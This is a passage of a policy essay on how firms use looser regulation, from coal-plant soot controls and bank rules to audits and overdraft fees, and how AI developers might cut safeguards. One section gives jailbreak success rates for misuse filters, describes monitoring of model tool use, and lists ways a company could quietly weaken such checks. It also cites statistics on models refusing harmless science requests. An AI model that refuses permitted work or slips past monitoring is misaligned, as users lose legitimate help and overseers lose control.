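The federal government shutdown of 2018–19 was an unusual test of this, because the law hadn't changed and everyone could expect the inspectors to return. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sent most of its staff home from December 29 to January 27, leaving fewer than 1,000 of more than 14,000 employees at work.

*Monitoring and Enforcement and Environmental Compliance* (Zhang, Li and Khanna, 2025) compared three pollutants from coal plants. Sensors in the chimneys measure sulfur dioxide and NOx continuously, even during a government shutdown. Soot had no such sensors, so enforcement depended much more on people. Many plants catch soot with *electrostatic precipitators*, which charge the particles and pull them onto metal plates. The precipitators use electricity that the plant could otherwise sell.

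The researchers had no chimney readings for soot, so they used NASA satellite measurements of haze within three kilometers of each plant. *Firm Behavior under Unanticipated Change in Regulation* (Zhang, Li and Khanna, 2020), their earlier draft, describes data for 204 plants. The shutdown affected all of them at once, leaving no separate control group, so the researchers compared each plant with itself on the same winter dates in the previous five years, adjusting for weather and electricity output.

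The draft study put the increase in haze near the coal plants at 15.43 percent. Wittenberg (2025), in *Coal pollution rose in last shutdown as EPA inspections stopped*, gives a range of 15 to 19 percent for the published study. Sulfur dioxide and NOx showed no detectable increase. In The Invading Sea (2025), an environmental news site, the researchers write that soot pollution returned to its earlier level once inspectors returned to work.

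The best evidence that the plants switched off their soot controls is that the other two pollutants didn't change. If cold weather had led plants to burn more coal, all three should have risen. Still air or smoke from neighboring chimneys could have raised haze alone, although the researchers adjusted for wind and rain. Haze also has many sources, so the 15 percent rise doesn't measure the plants' own emissions. If the plants caused all of it, their soot must have risen by more than 15 percent. The researchers say their "best guess" is that plants temporarily switched off their controls.

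Khanna compared the plants' conduct to speeding when there is little chance of getting a ticket. If she is right, operators relaxed a safeguard for a saving that might last only a few weeks. But the same plants continued to control the pollutants that sensors were still recording.

### The pandemic suspension of March 2020

On March 26, 2020, the EPA announced that it did not expect to penalize companies for missing routine monitoring, testing or reporting if the agency agreed that Covid-19 was the cause. The emission limits stayed in force, as explained in *Correcting the record on the EPA decision to ease reporting requirements*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank.

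*Deregulation in a Time of Pandemic* (Persico and Johnson, 2020) uses daily air readings from February 24 to April 25 to compare counties with at least six industrial sites that report toxic releases with counties that had fewer. After the announcement, fine-particle pollution in the more industrial counties rose by 0.82 micrograms per cubic meter relative to the others. The published version puts the increase at 11.8 percent.

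This is weaker evidence than the shutdown study. County monitors also pick up pollution from traffic, heating and farms, and lockdowns changed nearly all of these in the same weeks. The working paper's equation for pollution adjusts for stay-at-home orders and how far people traveled, but not for the date, so a seasonal change could have affected the result. The working paper also reports the same 0.82 micrograms as 9 percent in one passage and 12 percent in others.

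The clearest change was in testing. EDGI, a group that tracks federal environmental data, reports in *More Permission to Pollute* that companies carried out about 2,000 fewer chimney tests in March and April 2020 than in the same months of 2019, a 40 percent drop. Some testers probably couldn't travel, but when a company stops testing, regulators have no record showing whether it also stopped controlling its pollution.

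### Exemptions by email

In March 2025, the EPA set up an email address where companies could ask President Trump to exempt them from air pollution rules. *Trump Exempted Some of the Nation's Biggest Polluters From Air Quality Rules* (Olalde, 2026) counted more than 180 industrial facilities that received two-year exemptions, including 71 coal plants, about a third of the national total. The coal plants were exempted from a 2024 update to the Mercury and Air Toxics Standards that would have tightened the limit on soot, which regulators use as a stand-in for toxic metals. The EPA repealed the update in February 2026.

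The main analysis of what happened next comes from the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental advocacy group that sued to block the exemptions. NRDC reported in a press release that sulfur dioxide emissions rose 24 percent at the exempted plants in 2025 and 12.6 percent at other coal plants. The data come from the EPA, and journalists at E&E News found almost the same national increase, but its cause is disputed.

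A power plant can emit more because it generates more electricity or because it emits more per unit of electricity. Dividing the growth in emissions by the growth in generation separates these two causes. The first column below uses figures from NRDC's *Coal Pollution Spikes After Trump’s Free Pass to Pollute*, and the second uses figures from the E&E News report *Air pollution spikes as Trump doubles down on coal power* (Reilly, 2026).

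| Change from 2024 to 2025 | NRDC | Reilly |
|---|---:|---:|
| Sulfur dioxide from coal plants | +18.3% | +18.1% |
| Electricity from coal | +11% | +13% |
| Sulfur dioxide per unit of electricity | +6.6% | +4.5% |

Most of the increase therefore came from burning more coal. The rest, a rise in sulfur dioxide per unit of electricity, may be overstated. At the Limestone plant in Texas, reported emissions rose from about 4,500 to 17,000 tons, but its owner told Reilly that a monitor had broken down and that EPA rules for filling in missing data had inflated the figure. If that whole increase was an error, national emissions rose by 16 percent, and sulfur dioxide per unit of electricity rose by about 3 to 5 percent.

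The NOx figures are also evidence against widespread idling of pollution controls. Coal plants released 12 percent more NOx while generating 11 to 13 percent more electricity, so NOx per unit of electricity hardly changed. Operators might still have run their sulfur controls less, but NRDC acknowledges that some could have burned dirtier coal instead.

The exempted plants' larger increase doesn't prove that the exemptions led them to use their pollution controls less. The figures count total tons, so a plant that ran for more hours would show an increase even if its controls worked perfectly. Companies also chose whether to apply, so the exempted plants may already have differed from the others. An EPA spokesperson told Reilly that the mercury standards had "little or nothing to do" with sulfur dioxide or NOx. Amanda Levin, who did the NRDC analysis, thinks the plants that asked for exemptions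 were the most willing to take advantage of a permissive government. If so, they were partly responding early, because the tighter limits were not due to take effect until 2027.

It is unclear why many of these plants wanted an exemption. According to NRDC's *Trump Proclamation Exempts Nation’s Dirtiest Coal Plants*, their average soot emissions were 0.007 pounds per million British thermal units of fuel energy, already below the new limit of 0.010. In NRDC's *The Pollution That Causes Acid Rain Is Back on the Rise*, Levin says that more than 90 percent could have met the limit without buying equipment. She cites an EPA estimate that the controls cost $60,000 to $80,000 per unit each year to operate and maintain.

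The companies may have applied because sending an email took almost no effort. But the update would also have required plants to measure soot continuously instead of testing it a few times a year. After the shutdown, an operator had reason to value being able to adjust soot controls without a sensor recording it. This is only a guess about motive, but a company that already meets a limit can still gain from avoiding measurement that would force it to keep meeting that limit.

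### Why utilities defended the original mercury rule

Seven years earlier, much of the same industry had instead asked the EPA to keep the original mercury rule. In July 2018, Clean Energy Group (2018), a coalition of power companies, joined other industry associations and two unions in a letter urging the agency to leave the rule "in place and effective". The industry had earlier fought the rule in what E&E News' *In about-face, utilities urge EPA to keep mercury rule* calls an "epic legal battle", but by 2018 it had spent an estimated $18 billion on compliance, and the required controls were running at every plant that needed them.

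This is weaker support for the persistence view than it looks, because the letter gives a more specific reason. In many states, a utility can charge customers for equipment only if a state commission approves the expense. Some were still deciding whether customers should pay for the mercury controls and their upkeep. If the EPA had withdrawn the rule's legal basis, a commission could have asked why customers should pay for equipment that no law required. Bloomberg Law's *We Already Spent the Money, Keep Air Toxics Rule* (2018) reports that American Electric Power, Duke Energy and others said they couldn't recoup the money they had spent.

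The $18 billion gave the companies a reason to defend the rule, which helped them pass their costs on to customers. Because customers pay to run the equipment as well as to buy it, a utility saves little by switching it off. The letter therefore doesn't show that the companies would have kept running the controls at their own expense without a rule. In it, they even asked the EPA to consider less frequent testing at units that ran less often.

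In 2025, the tighter limits and continuous monitoring were not yet required, and the exemptions let companies postpone both. Firms can come to support a rule once they have paid to comply with it, but they may still resist the next one. AI developers have no commission that guarantees them payment for safeguards. They can raise prices to cover the cost only if customers accept the increase and rivals don't undercut them.

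### What AI safeguards cost to run

The power plant studies suggest that firms are most likely to cut back a safeguard when doing so saves a lot of money and outsiders can't see the change. The rest of this section applies that pattern to AI by inference. The costs are published, but the evidence that firms respond to them this way comes from coal plants.

Misuse filters have the most clearly documented drawbacks. Anthropic's first version, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), increased the computing needed to answer users by 23.7 percent. The researchers calculated this from a random sample of 1,000 exchanges on Claude.ai, counting how much text each filter would have to read and write. According to *Exstill* (2026), a paper on AI chips that reviews how developers screen traffic, the filters cut the success rate of attempts to get around Claude's restrictions from 86 to 4.4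 percent. They also raised refusals of ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points.

Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes a later, much cheaper system with two stages. A simple probe checks the model's internal activity during every conversation and passes only suspicious exchanges to a stronger filter. The system adds about 1 percent to computing costs, and over a month of real traffic it refused 0.05 percent of harmless requests. A developer that spends $1 billion a year on answering users would save only about $10 million in computing costs by switching these filters off, compared with $237 million for the previous version.

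But computing is only part of the running cost, and an AI filter needs somewhat more upkeep than a low-NOx burner. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), the paper on the newer version, notes that attackers usually find ways around defenses that once worked. A company therefore has to keep paying people to find and fix weaknesses. If it stops, the filter still runs but protects less over time.

The biggest drawback of safeguards may be that they frustrate customers, especially scientists. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that safeguards lowered Claude Fable 5's score on a test of graduate-level science questions from 93 to 56 percent. In *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, Anthropic acknowledges that it expected to block many legitimate biology requests at launch and accepted this because misuse could be catastrophic. The 0.05 percent refusal rate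 came from ordinary traffic on an earlier model, so it is weak evidence of how often Fable 5 blocked biologists' requests.

Refusal rates vary widely even among one company's models. *BioFirewall* (2026) tested three Claude models on screening biological sequences. Sonnet 5 refused 38 percent of the harmless sequences and Opus 4.8 refused 7 percent, while Haiku 4.5 refused none of the harmless sequences and none of the toxins. Some of these refusals may come from the models' training instead of separate filters, but the customer gets no answer either way.

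A developer can reduce this cost without removing any safeguards. Anthropic's *Fable safeguards jailbreak framework* explains that the company can adjust a filter's "safety margin", the probably harmless requests that it blocks as a precaution. Anthropic widened the margin for Fable 5. A company under pressure could narrow it again and still truthfully say that it screens every request. This would resemble turning down the ammonia, but a narrower margin can also mean that the filter has become more accurate. Outsiders would have to test it with dangerous requests to tell the difference. Many people try to get around the filters on public models, so those filters are easier to check than soot was during the shutdown.

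Safeguards that users never see are easier to switch off. *Exstill* reports that OpenAI says it uses significant computing power to monitor all tool use by its Astra model in external deployment for signs of misalignment. A company that checked only one session in ten would save roughly nine tenths of that computation, and customers would not notice. If it had promised to monitor every session, it would be breaking that promise, but outsiders would probably find out only if someone inside the company revealed it.

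| Safeguard | Main running cost | How a company could quietly reduce it | Would outsiders notice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse filters on public models | About 1% extra computing for one recent system; lost users; upkeep | Narrow the safety margin or stop updating | Often, if they test the filters |
| Monitoring of tool use | Significant computing cost, according to OpenAI | Check fewer sessions | Rarely |
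| Testing before release | Delayed sales and experts' time | Shorten tests or make them easier | Only if the company publishes enough detail, or outsiders run them |
| Security | Staff, upkeep and slower work | Review fewer alerts or grant more exceptions | Perhaps only after a theft |
| Safety staff | Salaries and computing for research | Move people or computing to product work | Departures yes, reassignments less often |
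| Documentation | Staff time | Repeat old text or leave out detail | Deletions yes, thinner analysis less often |

Of these safeguards, testing before release is probably the one a developer gains most by cutting when a rival is close behind. A developer that shortens a test keeps its test questions and laboratory contacts, so it can restore the longer test for the next model. The chance that a rule will return therefore gives it little reason to keep testing fully now. Power plants can similarly turn down the ammonia in a selective catalytic reduction (SCR) unit and turn it back up later. An outside evaluator with a fixed testing period would make a shortened test harder to hide.

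Security requires both one-time changes and continuing work. Once a company has rebuilt its systems so that few employees can copy a model's weights, undoing the change may save little. But staff also have to review alerts, remove old accounts and refuse colleagues who want a shortcut. Managers can let these routines lapse without changing any policy.

Safety teams are harder to cut and rebuild. Experienced researchers who leave may join a competitor, so *R* is high, and a company that expects regulation to return has good reason to keep them. It can still save money by moving them to other work or giving them less computing power, while keeping the team's name and headcount. Companies are probably least tempted to drop documentation, since it costs little and people would notice if it disappeared.

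If AI developers behave like the coal plants, they will first shorten tests and reduce the coverage of internal monitoring, and cut their public documents last. No developer is known to have switched off a working filter or test. This is encouraging about filters on public models, because outsiders can test those themselves, but much less so about safeguards that only the company can observe.

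## How banks and listed companies used looser rules

Finance is the best place to see what firms do with looser rules when nothing goes wrong at first. A bank that takes more risk can look healthier for years, because risky loans earn more interest until the borrowers stop paying, and other people bear part of the eventual losses. A coal plant that turns off its soot controls, by contrast, pollutes the air the same day. Severe AI risk is more like the bank's, because a developer that shortens its pathogen test will probably never see any harm from it, and any harm would fall mostly on strangers.

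### Capital and liquidity rules

*Capital* is the part of a bank's funding that belongs to its owners, so losses reduce it before they reach depositors. Regulators compare it with *risk-weighted assets*, a total in which a risky loan counts for more than a government bond. For the most reliable kind of capital, the minimum is 4.5 percent of that total. Banks also have to hold a further 2.5 percent or limit their dividends and bonuses, as the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, explains. *Liquidity* rules deal with a different danger, that a bank runs out of cash. The main one is

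liquidity coverage ratio = assets the bank can sell quickly ÷ net cash it would pay out in 30 days of stress

A bank with $90 billion of such assets and $100 billion of expected payments has a ratio of 90 percent and fails a 100 percent requirement. Both safeguards have running costs, because cash and government bonds usually earn less than loans, and owners expect a higher return on their money than depositors do.

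### What mid-sized banks did after 2018

After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress ordered stricter standards for banks with at least $50 billion in assets. In May 2018 it raised that threshold to $250 billion. Banks with less than $100 billion were exempt immediately. The Federal Reserve could keep the standards for banks between $100 billion and $250 billion, but in 2019 it eased many of those standards.

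*Regulatory Oversight and Bank Risk* (Chronopoulos, Wilson and Yilmaz, 2022) compared 20 banks whose assets were between the old and new thresholds with 71 banks that had $10 billion to $50 billion in assets. After the law passed, risk-weighted assets at the larger banks grew about 8 percentage points a year faster than at the smaller ones. The larger banks' capital ratios also slipped relative to the smaller banks', their share prices became more volatile, and they moved into riskier assets. This suggests that the growth reflected greater risk-taking as well as the expansion that supporters of the law wanted. The larger banks' profits rose and their compliance costs fell.

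Loans one to three months overdue increased slightly at the freed banks. Loans more than three months overdue also increased, but by too little to distinguish from chance. The data end in early 2020, less than two years after the law, so borrowers had had little time to default.

*Tailoring Regulations* (2021), a Liberty Street Economics blog post by two New York Fed researchers, made a narrower comparison and found a smaller effect. It followed banks that no longer had to meet the liquidity coverage ratio. Their easily sold assets fell by about 5 percentage points of total assets in a year, relative to similar banks still subject to the rule. The researchers called the decline "moderate and temporary", though 3 of the 5 points had not been regained by the end of 2019. They found little change in short-term borrowing or in the risk to other banks. Only four banks in the sample had gained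 the exemption, and at least one had held far more than the rule required, so the post is weak evidence for or against an effect from looser rules.

That year began before senators agreed on the bill in November 2017. Some of the decline may therefore have been an early response, but the researchers don't separate the months before the law from those after it.

### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB), which served technology start-ups, grew from $71 billion in assets to more than $211 billion between 2019 and 2021. It relied heavily on deposits too large for government insurance to cover in full. When interest rates rose in 2022, its bonds lost value, and its customers began to withdraw money. On March 8, 2023, it announced that it had sold securities and wanted to raise capital. Customers withdrew more than $40 billion the next day, and managers expected them to withdraw another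 $100 billion on March 10. California's regulator closed the bank that day.

The Federal Reserve's *Key Takeaways*, which summarize its April 2023 review, list the bank's managers first among the causes of its failure and its supervisors second. The managers had failed their internal liquidity tests, removed *hedges* (contracts that would have paid out as interest rates rose), and changed the assumptions behind their risk measurements when the results looked bad. Examiners noticed problems with interest-rate risk in 2020, 2021 and 2022 but issued no formal finding until November 2022. They were preparing to lower the bank's rating when it collapsed.

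The review lists the looser rules last, and says that stricter ones "may not have prevented the firm's failure". According to the Federal Reserve, SVB would have been about $14 billion short of the liquid assets required under the old rules in February 2023, only a tenth of the $140 billion that customers withdrew or were about to withdraw. Stress tests might not have helped much either. The Congressional Research Service's *Silicon Valley Bank, Signature Bank, and P.L. 115-174* notes that the Fed's severe scenario for 2022 assumed falling interest rates, while SVB lost money because rates rose. Most of the banks that benefited from the 2018 law also survived 2023, which suggests that SVB's managers made unusual mistakes.

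The better argument for the old rules is that SVB would have failed the full liquidity requirement in every month from March 2022, a year before the run. Managers would have had to find more liquid assets while they still had time. SVB would also have had to publish its liquidity ratio each quarter, so depositors could have seen the problem earlier. The Fed adds that SVB might instead have limited its foreign business to stay out of the strictest category.

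Weak supervision is also hard to separate from the rollback. The review found that, over the same years, a policy change required supervisors to gather more evidence and reduce the burden on banks. Staff became reluctant to escalate problems and hesitated to apply large-bank standards early "in light of policymaker directives". Blaming the supervisors therefore partly means blaming the same turn toward lighter regulation.

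The cause of Silicon Valley Bank's collapse is still disputed. The American Action Forum's *A Mea Culpa From the Fed on the Failure of Silicon Valley* attributes the collapse to inflation and the Fed's own rate increases rather than the 2018 law. *Fed’s Bowman says new external review of Silicon Valley Bank failure underway* (Schroeder, 2026) reports that Michelle Bowman, the Fed's top bank supervisor, ordered a new outside review and called the collapse "a failure of supervision and a failure of bank management". In a June letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), senators objected that the consulting firm she chose had ties to the architect of the 2019 loosening, which Bowman had voted for.

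She announced the first findings on September 18. *Regulatory risk aversion contributed to SVB failure* (2026) quotes her as saying that supervisors "knew, or should have known" about the risks a year before the collapse. *SVB report explores existing record, leaves new insights for later* (Campbell, 2026) says the preliminary report assesses three earlier government reviews. The report is therefore not yet a good reason to revise the 2023 account.

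### Audits that companies could stop buying

SVB was one firm, but exemptions from a rule on accounting checks affected thousands. Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after the Enron and WorldCom scandals. The Act requires managers of listed companies to assess their *internal controls*, the procedures that keep errors and fraud out of the accounts. An outside auditor must then test those controls.

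Companies with less than $75 million of publicly held shares never had to pay an auditor to test their internal controls. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) kept postponing their deadline, and in July 2010 Congress exempted them permanently. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, found in *Internal Controls* (2013) that some paid for the test anyway.

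| Year | Exempt companies that bought the audit | Share of exempt companies | Restated, with audit | Restated, without audit |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2007 | 160 | 2.9% | 7.5% | 9.6% |
| 2008 | 256 | 4.3% | 6.6% | 7.4% |
| 2009 | 435 | 6.9% | 5.5% | 6.6% |
| 2010 | 350 | 5.7% | 4.6% | 7.8% |
| 2011 | 299 | 5.5% | 7.7% | 7.6% |

The number of volunteers rose by 70 percent in 2009, when the rule was due to apply to these companies from the following June. GAO thinks some were preparing for it. After Congress exempted these companies, the number fell by almost a third in two years, but it stayed above the 2008 level. So part of the increase looks like early preparation that companies later dropped.

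From 2005 to 2011, an average of 7.5 percent of the exempt companies that volunteered for the audit restated their accounts each year, compared with 8.9 percent of the other exempt companies. This difference doesn't show that the audit prevented errors, because research that GAO cites found that volunteers tended to have better controls, and companies with good controls have less reason to avoid an audit.

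A second exemption is a better test of whether companies keep a practice once it becomes optional, because it released companies that had already been buying the internal control audit. The SEC's 2020 rule, *Accelerated Filer and Large Accelerated Filer Definitions* (Federal Register, 2020), exempted companies with less than $100 million in yearly revenue, even if investors held up to $700 million of their shares. Many were biotechnology firms with no product to sell yet. McCallen, Schmardebeck and colleagues found in *Financial Reporting Consequences of Exempting Low-Revenue Issuers from the Internal Control Audit* (2019, revised 2024) that the released companies rarely kept the audit.

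These companies had already paid to set up their controls, but the exemption could still spare them the recurring cost of the audit. GAO's *Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (2025) found that audit fees rose by a median of $219,000, or 13 percent, in the year a company became subject to the requirement. One biotechnology company expected the exemption to save it about $1 million in 2020 and planned to spend the money on research.

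McCallen and colleagues also compared the released companies with others just above the revenue threshold and found no increase in misstated accounts or reported weaknesses. This is the best support so far for the paperwork view, which holds that firms can drop some safeguards without much harm. The result on misstatements is more convincing than the one on weaknesses, because a company without the outside test mostly reports its own weaknesses. Official totals can also mislead. Audit Analytics' *Major Improvements Seen in ICFR Due to Filer Status Change* reports that the share of mid-sized companies with ineffective controls fell from 12.8 to 9.1 percent, partly because the SEC had moved companies out of that category.

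Under the exemption, managers still had to assess their companies' controls, and outside auditors still checked the accounts. So removing an AI developer's only external test would be a larger change.

### Overdraft fees after the cap disappeared

US banks charge an overdraft fee when they cover a payment that exceeds a customer's balance. If they refuse the payment, they may charge a nonsufficient funds fee. In 2021 and 2022, under pressure from regulators, several large banks cut or abolished these fees. The Congressional Research Service's *Congress Repeals CFPB's Overdraft Rule* cites research showing that banks' overdraft revenue fell between 2020 and 2023.

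In December 2024, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau adopted a rule that would have capped most overdraft fees at $5 from October 2025. According to the Congressional Research Service, banks could have charged more if they showed that their costs justified it, or if they treated overdrafts as ordinary credit. Congress repealed the rule before it took effect.

Banks mostly did not restore the old fees. Capital One, Citibank and Ally still charged nothing for overdrafts in 2026, and none of the 20 largest banks charged for refused payments, according to the National Consumer Law Center's *Overdraft Fees Rising In Absence of CFPB Rule* (2026). BMO retreated most clearly. It had cut its overdraft fee from $36 to $15, then raised it to $20 in 2026, which kept about three quarters of the original cut. It also lowered the threshold for charging the fee, from overdrafts of more than $50 to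 overdrafts of more than $20.

The National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group that wants stricter limits, emphasizes that banks and credit unions collected an estimated $12.4 billion from overdraft and related fees in 2025, up from $12.1 billion in 2024 (*Featured News*, 2026). This 2.5 percent increase doesn't necessarily mean that prices rose, since customers may have overdrawn more often. Consumers' Checkbook's *Overdraft Fees Remain Costly* cites a survey in which the average fee fell from $27.08 to $26.77. In the same survey, 94 percent of accounts still charged an overdraft fee, which means that many banks had never made a cut they could reverse.

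The threat of regulation seems to have started the cuts in overdraft fees, but it can't fully explain why they lasted after Congress removed the cap. Customers see an overdraft fee on their statement, and a bank that brings it back may lose them to one that charges nothing. The private benefit of keeping the cuts, *b* in the condition for keeping a safeguard, is therefore large. By contrast, hardly any customers would know that a company had stopped buying an audit of its internal controls. The two cases suggest that a safeguard's visibility to paying customers matters more than how long the firm has had it. Overdraft fees have had little time to rise, though, and BMO's change may be the first of several.

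### Why banks hold more capital than they must

At the end of 2022, SVB's capital was 12.1 percent of its risk-weighted assets, compared with 7 percent for the minimum plus the extra buffer. Banks commonly hold such a surplus, which could look like proof that firms protect themselves without being told to.

Banks hold surplus capital partly because of the rule itself. A bank that held exactly the minimum would break the rule after one bad quarter, and would then have to cut dividends or sell new shares when investors were most nervous. The Federal Reserve says banks hold extra liquid assets for similar reasons, because their liquidity ratios fluctuate and banks that publish these ratios know they will be compared with their peers.

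Suppose one bank always keeps its capital ratio 3 percentage points above the legal minimum, while another holds 10 percent because its investors insist on it. When the minimum is 7 percent, both hold 10 percent, so nobody can tell them apart by their ratios. If the government lowers the minimum to 5 percent, the first bank drops to 8 percent, cutting its capital by a fifth, while the second stays at 10 percent. Only the second bank's behavior supports the persistence view.

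After 2018, capital ratios at the banks freed from stricter rules slipped relative to smaller banks', and liquid assets fell and then partly recovered, so the freed banks gave up some of their protection but far from all of it. A bank's capital surplus can also depend on how regulators measure it. The looser rules let SVB ignore losses on bonds it was prepared to sell. Counting those losses would have lowered its capital ratio from 12.1 to 10.4 percent, still well above the minimum, but the bank suffered a run anyway.

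An AI developer that exceeds a legal testing requirement could resemble either bank. If the law requires six weeks of tests and the developer runs eight to leave a margin for delays, it may cut its tests to four weeks when the requirement falls to two.

### What carries over to AI developers

The delay between looser rules and visible harm is the part of this comparison that best applies to AI. SVB failed almost five years after Congress passed the 2018 law, and in the meantime the bank grew quickly and kept good ratings. A similar quiet period after a rollback of AI rules would be weak evidence about whether developers had become less safe.

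AI has no close equivalent to deposit insurance, which gives most bank customers little reason to monitor their bank but gives the government a reason to do so, because the insurance fund has to pay when a bank fails. No public fund has to pay if an AI model helps someone make a pathogen. Uninsured depositors can punish a reckless bank by withdrawing their money, although SVB's did so too late and all at once. An AI developer's customers have little reason to leave if it does a poor job of testing whether its models could help make a pathogen.

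AI also lacks standard measures of risk. Researchers could detect a 5-point fall in liquid assets because the banks all reported comparable figures. No equivalent ratio measures how well AI developers protect the public from their models, and each company largely designs and interprets its own tests. SVB's managers changed their assumptions when the results were inconvenient, and an AI developer could do the same with its danger thresholds. But a standard measure can be wrong for every company that uses it, as the Fed's scenario of falling interest rates was for banks.

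Banks have regular examiners with access to private records and the legal power to demand changes. AI developers mostly choose their outside evaluators and decide what those evaluators may see. Amodei's proposal to embed evaluators inside the companies would narrow that gap, but access wasn't enough at SVB. In November 2021, 16 months before the run on the bank, examiners issued a finding on its liquidity management that called for immediate attention. The Federal Reserve lists that finding among the bank's open problems. Embedded evaluators at an AI company would need a deadline for fixing each serious problem they find, and someone with the power to delay a model if the company misses it.

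## Whether firms expect the old rules to return

The last term in the condition for keeping a safeguard, c < b + pF + qR, depends on a political guess about *q*, the yearly chance that a repealed rule will return. A company that expects the rule to return has a reason to keep the safeguard, because otherwise it will have to pay *R* to rebuild it. Managers rarely publish their estimates of *q*, but investors' estimates are easier to observe because investors trade shares on them as soon as an election result is known.

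### How an event study works

An *event study* measures how much a share price moved beyond what the rest of the market would explain. Researchers use a year or so of ordinary trading to estimate each stock's *beta*, which is how much it usually moves when the market moves by 1 percent. In its simplest form, the calculation is

abnormal return = actual return − (beta × market return)

Suppose an oil refiner has a beta of 1.2. If the market rises 1 percent the day after an election and the refiner's shares rise 3 percent, its abnormal return is 1.8 percent. A single company may have had news of its own that day, so researchers compare hundreds of companies and adjust for other ways the election could have affected them, such as through taxes or trade. The event also has to surprise investors, since prices already include whatever they expected.

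Ramelli, Wagner and colleagues (2021), in *Investor Rewards to Climate Responsibility*, studied how 2,102 American stocks reacted to Donald Trump's victory in 2016 and to his choice of Scott Pruitt, four weeks later, to lead the Environmental Protection Agency. Trump's victory was a surprise, as the betting exchange Betfair gave Hillary Clinton an 83 percent chance on election day. Pruitt had taken 14 legal actions against the agency as Oklahoma's attorney general. His nomination was less surprising than the election, but it concerned only environmental policy, whereas the election changed expectations about almost everything.

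The researchers measured a company's current pollution and its preparations for stricter rules separately. They divided its yearly greenhouse gas emissions by its market value to get its *carbon intensity*. For *climate responsibility*, they used scores from two rating firms, which give companies credit for emission targets, investment in efficiency and plans for a low-carbon economy. The two measures were almost unrelated. The utility Xcel Energy emitted about 53 million tons in 2015 but scored as responsible because it had committed to cut its emissions by 60 percent. The software company Citrix did not score as responsible, although it emitted little.

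### A bet on stricter rules after Trump

Shares in carbon-intensive companies gained after the 2016 election, which is consistent with investors expecting looser rules. By a rough calculation from the published estimates, a company one standard deviation above the average in carbon intensity gained about 0.8 percentage points more than an average one on the first day.

Climate-responsible companies also gained, which is harder to explain. The table shows how much better or worse they did than similar companies in the same industry, using one of the two sets of ratings.

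| Event | After 3 trading days (percentage points) | After 10 trading days (percentage points) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Trump wins, November 2016 | +1.39 | +0.72 (not significant) |
| Trump nominates Pruitt, December 2016 | +0.57 | +1.07 |
| No declared winner, November 4–6, 2020 | −1.61 | |
| Networks declare Biden the winner, November 2020 | +1.07 | +3.12 |

Ramelli and colleagues explain the 2016 gain with what they call the *boomerang hypothesis*, that investors expected Trump's rollback to be temporary and to eventually provoke stricter climate rules than Clinton would have introduced. A temporary rollback alone would not explain the gain, because delaying rules reduces the value of preparing for them. Suppose preparation saves a company $10 million in each year that strict rules apply. If the rules start now and last 12 years, preparation is worth $120 million, ignoring discounting. If a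 president delays the same rules by four years, they apply for only eight, so preparation is worth $80 million and the prepared company's shares should fall. The shares should rise only if the later rules are much stricter, for example if preparation then saves $20 million a year and is worth $160 million over the eight years.

Financial analysts' forecasts are consistent with this. After the election, analysts raised their 2017 and 2018 profit forecasts for carbon-intensive companies but left those for climate-responsible companies about the same. If investors expected preparation to pay off, they must have expected it to happen after the period that most analysts' forecasts covered.

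The researchers also compared companies with different kinds of shareholders. They classed institutional investors, such as pension funds, as long-term if they traded unusually little. Carbon intensity raised share prices more where short-term investors held more of the stock, while climate responsibility raised them more where long-term investors held more. Over the first three days, each additional 10 percentage points of long-term ownership added about 1 point to the share-price gain from being among the most responsible quarter of companies. Working backward from their estimates, I calculate that these companies gained nothing extra unless long-term investors held about 47 percent of the institutions' shares. The difference was no longer statistically significant after ten days.

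### Other explanations for the gain

A longer rise in demand for green shares is unlikely to explain the gain, because the average daily link between climate responsibility and abnormal returns was close to zero in the year before the election. The first-day gain of 0.44 points in 2016 was about two and a half times the normal day-to-day variation in that link, though chance could still have contributed.

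Investors or consumers who disliked Trump's climate policy might also have favored green companies in response, without expecting any change in the law. Ramelli and colleagues include this possibility in their hypothesis, since stronger public concern would also make stricter laws more likely. But the two motives differ for a company deciding whether to keep a safeguard, because demand from customers and investors adds to *b*, the private benefit, and would matter even if no rule ever returned.

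The response to Pruitt's nomination fits the hypothesis less well. Carbon-intensive companies had no detectable gains from it, so investors apparently didn't expect it to loosen carbon rules in the near term. If so, it is unclear why the nomination would have made them expect a stronger reaction later.

The 2020 results show that climate-responsible shares did well when stricter policy became likely and badly when it became less likely. They are weaker evidence about what investors thought in 2016, because almost any theory predicts that such companies gain when a president with ambitious climate plans wins. News about Covid-19 vaccines also moved share prices in the days after the networks declared Biden the winner.

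### The opposite result in 2024

Strelenko (2025) compared Trump's 2016 and 2024 election wins in *Climate Risk Pricing and Policy Credibility*, a master's thesis at Utrecht University. Environmentally responsible companies gained 1.14 percentage points in 2016 and lost between 1.65 and 2.52 points in 2024, depending on the number of days counted.

The change in attitude was probably larger, because Trump's second victory was less surprising. If investors gave him a 17 percent chance in 2016, the 1.14-point gain after his win was only 83 percent of the full effect of a Trump presidency on these shares, which would be about +1.4 points. One prediction market gave him a 61 percent chance in early October 2024. If investors still believed that on election day, even the smaller loss of 1.65 points implies a full effect of about −4.2 points.

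*Political elections and market reactions* (Cosma, Cosma and colleagues, 2025) also found that S&P 500 companies with better environmental scores did worse around the 2024 election. Scores for developing green technology accounted for most of the effect, while scores for cutting emissions made no detectable difference. *The Stock Market's Anticipation of the Trump 2024 Election* (Koch and Schiereck, 2025) found that companies with a larger share of green revenue did worse after the vote. Investors had not gradually marked these companies down in the weeks before the vote, although they had reacted sharply to surprises earlier in the campaign.

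The result depends on how "green" is measured. *2024 US election* (Comincioli and Donadelli, 2026) sorted 2,430 companies in several ways. When it used environmental and social ratings, low-rated companies were more than 5 percentage points ahead of high-rated ones after ten days. When it used carbon emissions relative to revenue or staff, companies with lower emissions did better. The estimates also changed with the model used to predict normal returns.

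One reason for the reversal could be that investors stopped expecting stricter rules to follow Trump, or expected them to last only until the next Republican president. Federal climate policy had loosened after 2016, tightened after 2020 and was about to loosen again. A company that stayed prepared throughout the first rollback got about four years of favorable policy. The benefit of staying prepared depends on whether the rules return and how long they last.

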